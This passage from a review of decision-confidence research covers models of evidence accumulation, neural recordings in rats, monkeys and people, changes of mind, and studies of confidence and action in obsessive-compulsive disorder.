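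Varying reward size tests the second stage most directly, and the result is puzzling. *Neural and behavioral correlates of decision confidence* (Costa, 2014) reports experiments in which one of the two ports offered a larger reward for a block of trials. The waiting formula predicts longer waits at that port. Doubling a reward's value halves the threshold, from 0.30 to 0.15 in the earlier example, and lengthens each wait by 1.3 seconds. The rats chose the port with the larger reward more often, but they waited equally long at both.

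Confidence may have changed in the opposite direction. A rat with a bias towards the larger reward will sometimes choose that port on weak evidence, and Costa found that choices of the less rewarding port were more accurate. Lower confidence at the more rewarding port could have cancelled the effect of the lower threshold. Costa explains the result with a model that combines two estimates of confidence, only one of which is biased by reward. Comparing the waits at the two ports for choices made on equally strong evidence would show whether reward size had changed the threshold, but the experimenter can't observe a rat's evidence on a single trial.

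## Does confidence come from the same process as the choice?

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the rats' waiting but not their choices. This could happen if confidence and choice come from separate processes, but also if one process forms both and the silencing blocked only a later step. Researchers have therefore examined which moments of a stimulus affect the choice and which affect confidence, and what neurons do at those moments.

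### Four arrangements

Theorists have related confidence to the choice in four main ways. The "process" here may be a single accumulator or a race between two accumulators, one for each answer.

- One process settles the choice, and confidence depends on its state at that moment. Kiani and Shadlen's model has this form.
- One process settles the choice and then keeps running, so that confidence depends on a later total, as Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed in 2010.
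- Two processes take in much the same evidence, but each has its own noise and may stop at its own time.
- Confidence itself ends the decision. The observer commits when it is sure enough, whatever amount of evidence that takes.

In the last arrangement, where the observer decides once confidence reaches a fixed target, every choice would come with the same confidence. Suppose the observer doesn't know how strong the motion is, and s and c both equal 1 in the earlier formula. If the decision ends whenever v reaches 2, confidence is 0.84 after three steps and 0.75 after eight. An observer who waits for a confidence of 0.84 would also stop at 2 after three steps, but would need v to reach 3 after eight. Since people's confidence varies a great deal, something else would have to cause the variation, such as evidence that arrives after the choice or a target that drops over time.

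Some of these arrangements can be combined. A process that continues after the choice can also supply a provisional confidence before it, and a separate confidence process could determine when the choice process stops.

### Changes of mind

People sometimes begin to give one answer and then correct themselves. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) used these corrections to study what happens after a choice. Four people watched moving dots while holding a handle. When they were ready, they moved the handle to one of four targets to show both the direction they had chosen and whether their confidence was high or low. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved.

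The motion of the dots fluctuates randomly around its average, so the researchers could test when a little extra motion in one direction made a difference. Extra motion affected choice and confidence over the same period, from the start of the display until about 400 milliseconds before the hand moved. Motion after that came too late to affect the first report, because it takes time to see the dots and start a movement.

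The late motion still had an effect. On 2% to 9% of trials, depending on the person, the hand changed course on its way to a target. People changed their confidence more often than their choice of direction. The late motion tended to support their initial choice when they went from low to high confidence, and to oppose it when they went from high to low or switched direction.

Van den Berg and colleagues modeled the first reports with a race between two accumulators and a single map from evidence and time to the log odds of being correct. The model fit much worse when confidence depended on only the evidence or only the time. Letting the same race run for another 0.24 to 0.40 seconds accounted for the main features of the changes of mind.

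In most experiments, people choose first and rate their confidence afterwards. The researchers mimicked this by pairing each person's first choice with their final confidence. For each person and motion strength, they compared the odds of high confidence on correct trials with the odds on errors. The final confidence reports distinguished correct trials from errors better than the first reports did in 18 of 19 comparisons. Someone who saw only the first choices and the final confidence might conclude that confidence came from a separate, better-informed process, but in the model it came from a continuation of the original process.

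Late confidence that is more informative than the choice is therefore weak evidence for two processes. It doesn't rule them out, since both could receive the late evidence.

### Deliberating about both at once

Asking for confidence after the choice may encourage people to delay judging how confident they are. In *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch avoided this by training two monkeys to report their choice and confidence with one eye movement. The left and right sides of the screen each had a high-bet target and a low-bet target. A correct high bet earned more juice than a correct low bet. A wrong high bet led to a delay of two to three seconds, while a wrong low bet had no penalty.

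Over 216 sessions and about 203,000 trials, the monkeys were more accurate when they bet high, even when the researchers repeated exactly the same dots. They also tended to bet high less often when they took longer to decide.

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch compared two models. In the serial model, the monkey first chooses the direction and then accumulates more evidence to decide the bet. In the parallel model, two accumulators race, and the monkey uses the same evidence for both decisions. The winning accumulator determines the direction, while the state of the losing accumulator and the elapsed time determine confidence. The parallel model fit better, by about 55,000 points on the Bayesian information criterion for one monkey and 90,000 for the other.

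The two models also make different predictions about errors. The table uses the same formula as before, with a bound at 2. In both columns, the observer has reached the bound for the wrong answer. If accumulation continues, the motion pulls v back towards the right answer by an average of the size of the drift at each step.

| | Weak motion | Strong motion |
|---|---|---|
| Drift towards the right answer, per step | 0.1 | 0.8 |
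| Steps taken to reach the wrong bound | 8 | 3 |
| Confidence in the error at the moment of choice | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Confidence in the error two steps later | 0.71 | 0.56 |

At the moment of choice, the observer is more confident in the error it made with strong motion than in the one it made with weaker motion, because the strong-motion error came sooner. Two steps later it is less confident in the strong-motion error, because it has since received more evidence against it.

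The monkeys' bets resembled the first pattern, with more high bets on errors when the motion was stronger. Three of the four people who moved a handle showed the same pattern in their first reports. The serial model predicted the opposite. Confidence on errors sometimes rises with stimulus strength and sometimes falls, which may also depend on how soon after the choice people or animals report their confidence.

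Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch did not fit a hybrid model in which parallel accumulation continues for a while after the choice. Such a model could produce either pattern, depending on how long the extra period lasts. Their results therefore count against the idea that monkeys always choose before they begin to assess their confidence, but are compatible with some later processing. The monkeys sometimes made a second eye movement soon after the first, and these corrections were more likely to turn an error into a correct answer when the motion was strong.

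As in the experiment with the handle, fluctuations in the dots affected the choice and the bet over largely the same period. But these results are averages across trials, so a monkey that settled the direction first on half of trials and the bet first on the other half could produce the same overlap. Recordings from neurons helped because they could follow single trials.

The researchers recorded 407 neurons in LIP, the parietal area that Kiani and Shadlen had studied. They trained one statistical decoder to predict the direction from the neurons' activity and another to predict the bet. Both did better than chance from about 200 milliseconds after the motion began. While the monkey was deliberating, the strength of the direction signal and the bet signal were most closely related when measured at the same moment. The direction signal peaked just before the eye movement, and the bet signal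 peaked about 100 milliseconds after it. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch suggest that the late peak may reflect continued evaluation of the evidence, but they can't rule out that it reflects the expectation of a reward or penalty.

### Shared neurons, different weights

Choice and confidence could develop at the same time and still depend on different neurons. A decoder weights each neuron by how much its activity contributes to the prediction. If some neurons served the choice and others served the bet, the weights should have formed two groups. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch found no such division. Neurons with large weights for direction tended to have somewhat larger weights for the bet too, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.21 in the two monkeys.

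Zylberberg and Shadlen examined the neurons more closely, using simultaneous recordings of 54 to 203 of them in two other monkeys. They tested the balance-of-evidence rule, which implies that only the losing accumulator carries information about whether the choice is right, because the winning one always ends at its bound.

Instead, the activity of neurons representing the winner predicted accuracy better than that of neurons representing the loser in the 100 milliseconds ending 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. The area under the ROC curve was 0.72 for the winners.

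This is possible because the neurons reach a standard level only on average. Suppose one neuron fires at 30 spikes per second after a quick decision about strong motion and 20 after a slow decision about weak motion, while another does the opposite. Their average is 25 in both cases, but the difference between them is +10 after the quick decision and −10 after the slow one. Zylberberg and Shadlen found some neurons that were more active after strong motion and fast choices, some that were more active after slow choices, and others that did reach a standard level. The average activity of each of the first two groups, two numbers per trial, predicted accuracy about as well as all the neurons together.

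The groups also differed in how long evidence affected them. When the researchers added a brief pulse of motion to the display, its effect faded quickly in the neurons that reflected motion strength but persisted in those that reflected elapsed time. The population therefore carries information about both evidence and time, from which an observer could compute the probability of being correct.

The weights that best predicted accuracy were quite different from those that best predicted direction. Treated as vectors with one entry per neuron, the two sets of weights were about 75 degrees apart on average. Using the direction weights to predict accuracy lowered the area under the curve from 0.72 to 0.57. Yet information about direction and accuracy appeared at nearly the same time, 165 and 187 milliseconds after the motion began, and the difference was not reliable.

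One population of neurons could thus supply two readouts. This would help reconcile the recordings from LIP with the effects of silencing other areas. If one downstream area reads out the choice and another reads out confidence, damage to the second would disrupt an animal's bets or waiting times without making its choices worse.

It is still uncertain whether a monkey's brain uses the information in this way. These monkeys never reported their confidence, so Zylberberg and Shadlen could show only that their decoded signal behaved like the reports of the people with the handle. It rose with motion strength, even on errors, and fell with response time. In older recordings where one direction was correct 80% of the time, the signal was also higher when the monkey chose the more likely direction. But like the confidence signals in rats, it could equally be an expectation of reward.

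### Does confidence start where the choice ended?

People's confidence could depend on a continuation of the process behind the choice or on a new process. Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, with 14 participants who each completed 2,160 trials. Participants had 1.5 seconds to report which way some dots were moving. The dots then kept moving until the participant gave a rating on a six-point scale from "certain left" to "certain right", which allowed for changes of mind. The deadline for the rating was 0.7 seconds in some blocks and 3 seconds in others.

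People made little use of the longer deadline. On average they gave their confidence rating 0.38 seconds after the choice, compared with 0.23 seconds under the shorter deadline. The shorter deadline still lowered their metacognitive sensitivity, but it didn't reliably change their average confidence. This is consistent with the idea that people normally keep gathering evidence after they choose, and that the shorter deadline interrupts them.

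Grogan and colleagues fitted four models, which differed in where accumulation for confidence starts and what ends it. Accumulation started either from wherever the choice ended or from the same new starting point on every trial. It ended either when a timer ran out or when it reached one of a second pair of bounds, which draw closer together over time. People's behaviour clearly favoured bounds over a timer, but it did not settle where accumulation starts. On average, the fits slightly favoured a new starting point, while the model that continued from the end of the choice better reproduced how well the ratings separated correct choices from errors.

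Models like these are hard to tell apart when the bound on the choice is constant, because a process that continues from the choice would then start with the same amount of evidence on every trial. In this experiment, the fitted bound shrank as the deadline approached. Suppose a bound begins at 2 and shrinks by 0.1 per step. A choice after three steps ends with 1.7 units of evidence, and a choice after twelve steps ends with 0.8. The next process therefore starts with more evidence after the quicker choice if it continues from where the choice ended, but not if its starting point is fixed.

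The researchers looked for this advantage in the centro-parietal positivity, an electrical signal at the scalp that grows as people gather evidence, whichever answer the evidence favours. The signal was larger on trials that people later rated with more certainty. The difference began about half a second before their first response and lasted until the rating. The continuing model reproduced this difference. The model with a new starting point predicted almost no difference, even when the researchers let evidence strength vary from trial to trial in a way that affected both processes. They also simulated a separate second signal that incorporated the evidence already gathered, but it matched the recordings poorly.

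eLife published two reviews with the paper, and the reviewers had serious reservations about the neural comparison. One pointed out that the comparison tests whether confidence has access to the evidence behind the choice, but a separate process could have this access too. Such a process might combine the state of the choice with other cues, such as response time or how clear the stimulus looked, and the researchers had ruled out only one version of that idea. The reviewer also objected that they had compared the simulated and recorded signals by eye, without measuring how well each model fit.

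The fitted drift rates are another reason for doubt. In the continuing model, evidence accumulates more than twice as fast after the choice (a drift of 1.69) as before it (0.75). The researchers suggest that people give more weight to evidence that arrives after they choose. But the ratings came so quickly that, as the reviewer noted, people may have been reporting a confidence that was mostly settled by the time they responded. That would be closer to the first of the four arrangements than to the second.

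The other reviewer thought the elaborate simulations added little to the simple finding that the signal before the choice predicts the later confidence rating. A model with no connection between the periods before and after the choice could not have reproduced this. Both models also wrongly predicted a smaller signal under the shorter deadline. The results are a good reason to reject a confidence process that does not depend on how the choice ended, but a much weaker reason to reject a separate process that uses the choice as its starting point.

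### Early and late signals

Brain activity before a choice can predict confidence even if the brain has not yet computed confidence. If confidence depends on the total evidence gathered by some later time, that total includes the evidence gathered before the choice. Trials that end with high confidence will therefore tend to have had more evidence early on, so brain activity before the choice will differ between trials with high and low final ratings.

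This complicates the results of Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*. They analyzed data from 21 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients moved a mouse to one of two targets to report which direction dots were moving, then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers treated the start of the mouse movement as the moment of decision.

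For 13 of the 15 patients modelled, a model in which evidence kept accumulating after the decision fit better than one in which it stopped at the decision. The best-fitting time for reading out confidence averaged 0.3 seconds after the decision. Patients with later readout times had higher metacognitive sensitivity. The dots stayed on the screen during the movement, so part of this benefit could have come from new information.

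At 41 of the 102 recording sites that responded to the dots, activity rose faster on trials with faster decisions, which is a common sign of accumulating evidence. Two areas showed this sign and also reflected confidence. In the pre-supplementary motor area, near the midline of the frontal lobe, activity was related to confidence before the decision, but this relationship had faded by the time the hand moved. In the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, the relationship appeared later and lasted well beyond the decision.

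These patterns need not reflect separate early and late confidence processes. Goueytes and colleagues reproduced both with a single model, by stopping the accumulation at the decision in one case and letting it continue in the other. They acknowledge that the early pattern could also arise from sorting trials by a confidence that another area computes later. They could not compare the two areas statistically, because no patient had enough responsive sites in both. Their main analyses also left out error trials, where choice and later confidence should differ most.

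Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected confidence after the decision, but the region as a whole did not show the sign of accumulating evidence. Goueytes and colleagues suggest that areas like this may combine the output of areas that do accumulate it. This resembles Lak and colleagues' view that the rat orbitofrontal cortex receives confidence signals from elsewhere in the brain. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* also traces activity related to confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex and the superior parietal cortex, and reports that these areas were engaged even after people had committed to a choice.

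### When the choice stops first

The best behavioural evidence that choice and confidence come from partly separate processes is from a task in which people apparently did not use all the available evidence for their choices. In *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020) showed 20 people sequences of tilted gratings, four per second. The tilts in each sequence came from one of two overlapping distributions, and people had to decide which. Each grating provided a known amount of evidence.

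In one part of the experiment, people answered whenever they felt ready, after 10.5 gratings on average. The researchers then secretly replayed the same sequences with a different number of gratings. This time, people had to wait for a signal before answering and also rated their confidence. When a sequence was two gratings shorter than the shortest one a person had needed before, sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.50 to 1.01. When it was four gratings longer than the longest one, sensitivity barely changed, from 1.77 to 1.85.

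People may therefore have made up their minds before the sequence ended and ignored the rest. A model with such a hidden bound explained their choices better than a model without one. Pupil measurements gave this idea some support. When people could choose when to answer, their pupils widened around the time of the response. In the longer replayed sequences, their pupils widened between about 3.9 and 1.9 seconds before the response, as if they had already decided.

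Adding a hidden bound to the model did not reliably improve its fit to the confidence ratings. Balsdon and colleagues conclude that participants kept using evidence for their confidence after they had stopped using it for the choice. The contrast between choices and ratings is less sharp than this suggests, because a bound shared with the choice came fairly close to reliably improving the fit to the ratings (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not test whether the bound's effect differed between the two.

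If confidence used exactly the same evidence as the choice, one estimate of the noise should describe both. But fitting the confidence ratings required more noise than fitting the choices, and people weighted early and late gratings more evenly when rating their confidence. People with noisier choices also had noisier confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The researchers therefore propose that two accumulators receive the same noisy evidence and that the confidence accumulator then adds its own noise. This is similar to Fleming and Daw's second-order model, where choice and confidence have separate but correlated variables.

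However, the extra noise may arise at the action stage, when people turn their confidence into a rating, rather than while confidence is forming. A model with the noise at that stage fit just as well as one with the noise during accumulation. But noise at the action stage would not explain why people weighted the gratings differently.

Balsdon and colleagues also propose that confidence controls when people stop gathering evidence and choose. In another session, they asked the same people to answer as soon as they thought they had a 70%, 85% or 90% chance of being correct. People waited for 6.5, 11.5 and 15.0 gratings, and were right 72%, 80% and 82% of the time. Those who adjusted their stopping point more appropriately between targets also tended to have higher metacognitive efficiency in the replay task. Neither ability was related to how noisy people's choices were.

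This favours the fourth arrangement, in which confidence ends the decision. But the instructions told people to stop at a given level of confidence, so some relationship between the two abilities is unsurprising. Balsdon and colleagues accept that their correlation doesn't establish a cause, and that people may not use confidence to decide when to stop unless asked to.

### An action threshold after a shared process

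Even if choice and confidence come from one process, the brain still has to turn confidence into a report. In the model that van den Berg and colleagues fitted to the handle movements, a person reports high or low confidence depending on a threshold on the log odds, which is separate from the bound. To earn the most points, people should have reported high confidence whenever their chance of being correct was above two thirds. The fitted thresholds were between 0.71 and 0.78. A different scoring rule should move this threshold without changing how evidence accumulates, but the experiment used only one rule.

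In the model, the threshold for high confidence moved within a trial. Once a person was heading for a low-confidence target, switching to a high-confidence one required more confidence than the original threshold. The fitted values imply that the threshold rose to between 0.84 and 0.93, which makes sense because redirecting the hand takes effort. The same continuing process thus supplied the confidence for both the initial choice and any later switch, while the level people required changed. The researchers inferred this change from extra parameters they had added to explain the changes of mind, so it is weaker evidence than a shift produced by changing the rewards.

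The continuing model that Grogan and colleagues favour also has a second stage, in which five cut-offs divide the accumulated evidence into six ratings and some noise enters. One reviewer remarked that this noise looks more like an unreliable mapping from decision to action than part of the decision. If so, it could lower metacognitive sensitivity in the same way as an unstable cut-off.

The action stage can be harder to see in experiments where the animal reports its choice and confidence together. In Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's task, the high and low bets were always available at known places on the screen, so the LIP signal that predicted the bet may have been partly a plan to look at one of the targets. Confidence and the action it guided developed together, whereas in Kiani and Shadlen's experiment the plan to opt out appeared only after the sure target did. The time between the two stages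 seems to depend on when the animal learns which actions are available.

Stopping is a special case because it affects the evidence that confidence depends on. When Balsdon and colleagues raised the target from 70% to 90%, they in effect raised an action threshold, and people looked at more than twice as many gratings. The extra evidence made them more accurate and should also have made them more confident. In a task like this, changing the threshold changes confidence even if the brain computes confidence the same way. In the replay task, the experimenter decides how much evidence people see, so any change in their ratings must have another cause.

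## Do confidence and the actions it guides come apart in people?

People can rate their confidence as well as act on it, so experimenters can test whether one changes without the other. But many studies measure only one stage and infer the other from a model or a different experiment.

### Acting on doubt

People usually feel less confident when they are more likely to be wrong, so it is hard to tell whether they act on their confidence or on the difficulty of the task. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) dealt with this by creating two kinds of colour judgment that people got right equally often but with different levels of confidence. People asked for further information more often in the condition where they were less confident. The study measured confidence through ratings and action through requests for information, so neither had to be inferred. However, the colours varied more in one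 condition than in the other, and variable colours might make people want another look for reasons other than doubt.

Confidence can also affect how carefully people make their next decision. *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (van den Berg, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2016) tested this with three people, who judged the direction of two patches of moving dots, one after the other. The dots moved left or right in the first patch and up or down in the second. People earned a reward only if they got both right, and they received no feedback until they had judged both.

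When a reward depends on getting two answers right, someone who doubts the first has less to gain from taking care over the second. Suppose that looking for longer would raise the chance of getting the second answer right from 0.80 to 0.90, but the extra time is equivalent to losing 0.08 of the reward. If confidence in the first answer is 0.95, the longer look adds 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095, of the reward on average, which is more than the 0.08 lost. If confidence is 0.65, it adds only 0.065, and the person should answer sooner.

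All three people behaved roughly like this. They were slower and more accurate on the second decision when they had got the first one right, although nobody had told them it was right. Lapses of attention that lasted through both decisions can't fully explain this, because the strength of the first motion also affected the speed of the second decision, and the experimenters had set the strengths of the two motions independently. The last decision of one trial also had no such effect on the first decision of the next, when a new reward was at stake.

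Van den Berg and Zylberberg's team measured the second decision directly but had to estimate confidence in the first, because asking for a rating between the two might have interfered with the second. They collected ratings on trials with a single decision and used motion strength, response time and accuracy to estimate what people's ratings would have been on the two-decision trials. On the single-decision trials, this method accounted for 68%, 56% and 46% of the variation in the three people's ratings. A drift-diffusion model fit the second decisions best if the bound rose with estimated confidence in the first. Estimated confidence explained the bound better than motion strength alone for two people, and slightly worse for the third.

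In this task, the meta-decision sets the bound for a new first-order decision, so the two stages form a loop. Confidence in one choice affects how much evidence the person gathers for the next, which in turn affects their confidence in that next choice.

A more direct way to relate confidence to action is to ask people for a rating and then let them reconsider. In Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026), *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, 34 people judged which of two circles was larger, rated their confidence from 1 to 50, and then judged the same circles again. The researchers split the trials at each level of difficulty into high and low initial confidence. People changed their answer on 12% of the high-confidence trials and 20.5% of the low-confidence ones. In a regression that also included difficulty and whether the first answer was right,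 the odds of switching fell by about a third for each standard deviation increase in confidence.

This study measured both stages, but the link between them is weaker evidence that confidence guides switching than it seems. People saw the same circles twice, but the noise in their perception differed between viewings. Suppose the observer in the worked example receives a second sample of evidence, adds it to the first and answers again without using its confidence. It will change its answer 33% of the time if the first sample was 0.3 (a confidence of 0.65), but only 2% of the time if it was 1.5 (a confidence of 0.95). Weak evidence produces both low confidence and later reversals, so low confidence would predict switching even if it had no effect on switching.

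Brain scans from 32 of these people showed activity related to initial confidence in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, and activity related to switching further back, in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. The two patterns overlapped in a region between them. This would fit with different areas forming confidence and acting on it, but the researchers measured confidence-related activity during the first decision and switching-related activity during the second, so the areas may differ because people were doing different things.

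### Saying more or less than one feels

A doctor may sound more certain than she is to reassure a patient. In such cases, the speaker deliberately expresses a different level of confidence from the one she has. Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020), in *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, reproduced this in the laboratory with 28 people who, as part of a pair, judged the direction of moving dots.

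Each person worked with four simulated partners who were all as accurate as the person, but some tended to report much higher confidence than others. After choosing a direction, the person saw which partner they were paired with on that trial and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The answer with the higher rating became the pair's answer. If one member of a pair always gives higher ratings, the other can never correct that member's mistakes, so people did best by matching their partner's average confidence. This meant understating their confidence with a cautious partner and overstating it with a bold one.

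People's ratings rose with the strength of the motion and with the partner's usual confidence, and the two effects did not interact. For equally clear motion, a person would therefore give a higher rating when paired with a confident partner than with a cautious one. This is the clearest example in people of a deliberate change in the second stage, because the partner did not affect whether the person's own answer was right.

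The researchers measured the public report and inferred the private confidence. They used each person's earlier ratings to estimate how motion strength, response time and each partner affected those ratings. They then set the partners' effects to zero to predict what the person would have reported without a partner. This calculation assumes that partners affect only the report. If working with a bold partner made people feel surer, the researchers would mistake that change in confidence for a change in reporting.

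Activity in the lateral frontal pole, at the front and side of the brain, was higher when the partner was unusually cautious or unusually bold, the two cases that required the largest adjustments. It was also higher when people knew their partner's identity than when it was hidden. The researchers measured this activity before the rating scale appeared. Because the marker on the scale started at a random position, people could not yet have planned their button presses.

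Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, by contrast, was related first to the estimated private confidence and, a few seconds later, to the rating people gave. It also became more closely linked to activity in the lateral frontal pole when people had to adjust their rating more. Bang and colleagues conclude that the lateral frontal pole helps translate private confidence into a suitable report, which supports the role Fleming had suggested for the frontopolar cortex. They say this region has no counterpart in the monkey brain, so the experiments that silenced the front of monkeys' brains may not test the idea directly.

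### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

Scans can show that an area is active during the translation, but not that the area is necessary for it. Fleming's review cites several studies in which damage or temporary disruption to the front of the prefrontal cortex changed confidence or metacognition without changing first-order performance. In one of them, Fleming and colleagues (2014) tested patients with lesions in this area. The patients' confidence ratings were less informative about their accuracy in perceptual judgments, but not in memory judgments.

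Those ratings were the only measure of confidence, so the lesions could have affected either the formation of confidence or its translation into a rating. According to Bang and colleagues, people with a well-developed frontal pole may give more informative ratings because they keep this translation stable, not because they have more insight. But a general problem with using the scale should also have affected the patients' ratings of their memory. As with the monkeys whose bets went wrong only for older memories, the selective impairment suggests that the lesions disrupted the formation of confidence, unless the brain translates confidence separately for each kind of judgment.

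Shekhar and Rahnev (2018) used magnetic pulses to disrupt two prefrontal areas in healthy people while they formed their confidence in a visual judgment. Pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lowered their confidence ratings. Pulses to the anterior prefrontal cortex made the ratings more informative about accuracy, but only in the second half of each block of trials. Shekhar and Rahnev proposed that the dorsolateral area reads out the strength of the evidence and that the anterior area turns it into a confidence judgment, perhaps using other information as well.

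This result separates two influences on ratings, but they do not have to correspond to confidence formation and the action threshold. Either effect could come from confidence itself or from the standards people apply when using the scale. Offering people bets as well as a rating scale would have helped distinguish these explanations, because a change in how people use the scale need not affect their bets.

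### Compulsive behaviour

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often recognise that their rituals are excessive but can't stop performing them. Someone may know that the door is locked and still go back to check. If this reflects a general gap between belief and action, people with OCD should have normal confidence, but it should affect their actions less.

Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, tested 24 people with OCD and 25 without it. On each trial, people placed a bucket on the edge of a ring where they expected a particle to land, and rated how confident they were of catching it. The particle then flew from the centre of the ring to its edge. The particles landed scattered around one point, which had a one-in-eight chance of suddenly moving on each trial.

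After a sudden move, a good player loses confidence and shifts the bucket a long way. As particles land near the new point, the player becomes more confident and responds less to each miss. The learning rate measures this response as the distance the bucket moves divided by the size of the last miss. It averaged 0.31 in the comparison group and 0.52 in the patients. On average, then, a miss of 20 degrees would lead the comparison group to move the bucket about 6 degrees and the patients about 10.

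The patients therefore kept chasing the latest particle when they should have relied on the average of many. But their confidence fell after each sudden move and recovered afterwards much as the other group's did. The relationship between changes in confidence and how far people moved the bucket was less than half as strong in the patients (a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.12). It was weakest in those with the most severe symptoms.

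Vaghi and colleagues measured confidence and action and interpret the result as a separation between the two. But placing the bucket is a first-order decision about where the particle will land, and the confidence rating is about that decision. If a patient places the bucket badly but is as confident as someone who places it well, the patient's confidence does not track the quality of the choice. The result may therefore involve a separation between choice and confidence as well as between confidence and action. The comparison also used standardised ratings, which removed any difference in overall confidence between the two groups.

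*The metacognitive paradox of OCD* (2025) reports that, in a different learning task, patients were less confident on average than other people, although their confidence ratings followed the evidence more closely from trial to trial. It is therefore difficult to describe the first stage, confidence, as simply intact in OCD.

Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity* (Seow and Gillan, 2020), an online study of 437 people, also found a weaker link between confidence and action in people with more symptoms of OCD. The link was weaker in people with several other kinds of psychiatric symptoms too, and a general tendency towards compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts explained the pattern. But people with this tendency also had inflated confidence and made less use of some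 kinds of evidence when updating it, so at least part of the problem in this sample was in the first stage.

*Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Marzuki, Vaghi and colleagues, 2022) tested 27 adolescents with OCD and 46 without it on the task. The patients again moved the bucket too much, mainly after small misses. But the link between their confidence and their actions was about as strong as in the other group (0.044 compared with 0.053).

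*Consistency within change* (2024), another replication attempt, also examined how stable the link between confidence and action is in individual people. In it, 219 people from the general population did the task twice, about three months apart. The strength of the link was fairly consistent within a session but not between sessions, where its reliability was only 0.43. It was unrelated to OCD symptoms (correlation −0.004). Low reliability weakens correlations, but it probably doesn't fully explain this result, because a true correlation of 0.3 would still appear as about 0.2, which a sample of 219 is usually large enough to detect.

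A different task makes the two stages easier to tell apart. Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, asked 600 people to remember where to drag certain circles on a screen. On each trial, people could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each circle they got right, or use reminders and earn between 2 and 9.

Suppose someone gets 60% right from memory, earning 10 points for each correct answer, and 100% right with reminders. They should use reminders whenever a correct answer with one earns more than 6 points. If they wrongly believe that their memory is 80% accurate, they will use reminders only above 8 points, which is sensible given that belief. If they know that the true figure is 60% and still wait for 8 points, the problem is in the second stage, where confidence guides action.

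On average, people used reminders more than their accuracy justified, but this tendency was weaker in more compulsive people. More compulsive people were also more confident in their memory relative to its accuracy, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in reminder use. The rest could reflect a different threshold for accepting help, and Boldt and colleagues suggest that some people may feel they ought to remember everything unaided. The link between confidence and reminder use was no weaker in more compulsive people, but the researchers caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They also asked about confidence only once, before people had heard about reminders.

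Compulsive people may therefore have unusual confidence and, for other reasons, an unusual readiness to act, without being worse at using their confidence. The evidence that the link between confidence and action is itself disrupted comes largely from the learning task, where even studies with the same design have produced conflicting results.

### Movements that change confidence

Making a movement can change how confident people say they are, although in a simple two-stage account information flows from confidence to action. Filevich and colleagues had 23 people watch a display that alternated between two directions of motion for five seconds, then judge which direction had been on the screen for longer. On some trials, people also pressed keys to follow the motion as it changed. Pressing the keys raised their confidence ratings slightly, but their accuracy stayed at 72%.

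On half the trials, people rated their confidence without first giving an answer. Skipping the answer had no clear effect on their ratings, even though quicker answers came with higher confidence on the other trials. The finding therefore concerns movements made while watching, not the act of choosing. The researchers suggest that the key presses may have made people readier to give high ratings by providing additional information.

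Loretani, Bédé and colleagues (2026), in *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions*, looked for an effect of movement on information seeking rather than on confidence ratings. They showed 24 people a briefly flashed patch of stripes and asked whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal. People answered by clicking inside a large circle or a very small one, and could then ask to see the patch again. After allowing for the time the movement took, the researchers found that people asked to see the patch again on 53% of trials with large circles and 46% with small ones.

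The size of the circle did not affect when people committed to an answer, and it had no reliable overall effect on their accuracy. Within each condition, slower movements went with more requests for another look, so people were not simply using the longer movement to think. Sanchez and colleagues had previously found that precise movements raise confidence ratings. Loretani and colleagues conclude that precise movements make people more confident, which reduces their desire for more information.

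In this experiment, however, the researchers measured requests for a second look and inferred confidence from them. A demanding movement might instead make people more reluctant to reopen a question they have just answered, which would change the action threshold rather than their confidence. This reluctance could not have come from having to repeat the precise movement, since nobody had to do so after a second look. The higher ratings in the earlier experiment support a change in confidence, but feeling committed to an answer could affect ratings and requests in the same way.

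Neither experiment shows that the action guided by confidence changes confidence itself. Clicking on a circle reports the first-order choice, while asking to see the patch again is the meta-decision. An effect of the click on confidence therefore makes it harder to separate choosing from forming confidence. It would be harder to separate confidence from the action it guides if asking for another look, or the prospect of asking, changed the person's confidence.

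### Bets and ratings

If the brain forms one confidence estimate and uses it for many actions, then bets and ratings should contain the same information, apart from any noise added when people respond. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 204 people. Participants listened to a sequence of seven tones and then judged whether a second sequence matched it. Before hearing the second sequence, one group reported whether they remembered the first, while the other group chose between a safe bet and a risky bet. The safe bet earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for an error, and the risky bet earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 1 for an error.

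The groups were equally accurate at matching the tones, but the bets had higher metacognitive efficiency than the reports. Nagamura and colleagues suggest that putting a belief into words may add noise, or that the risk of losing points may make people more careful.

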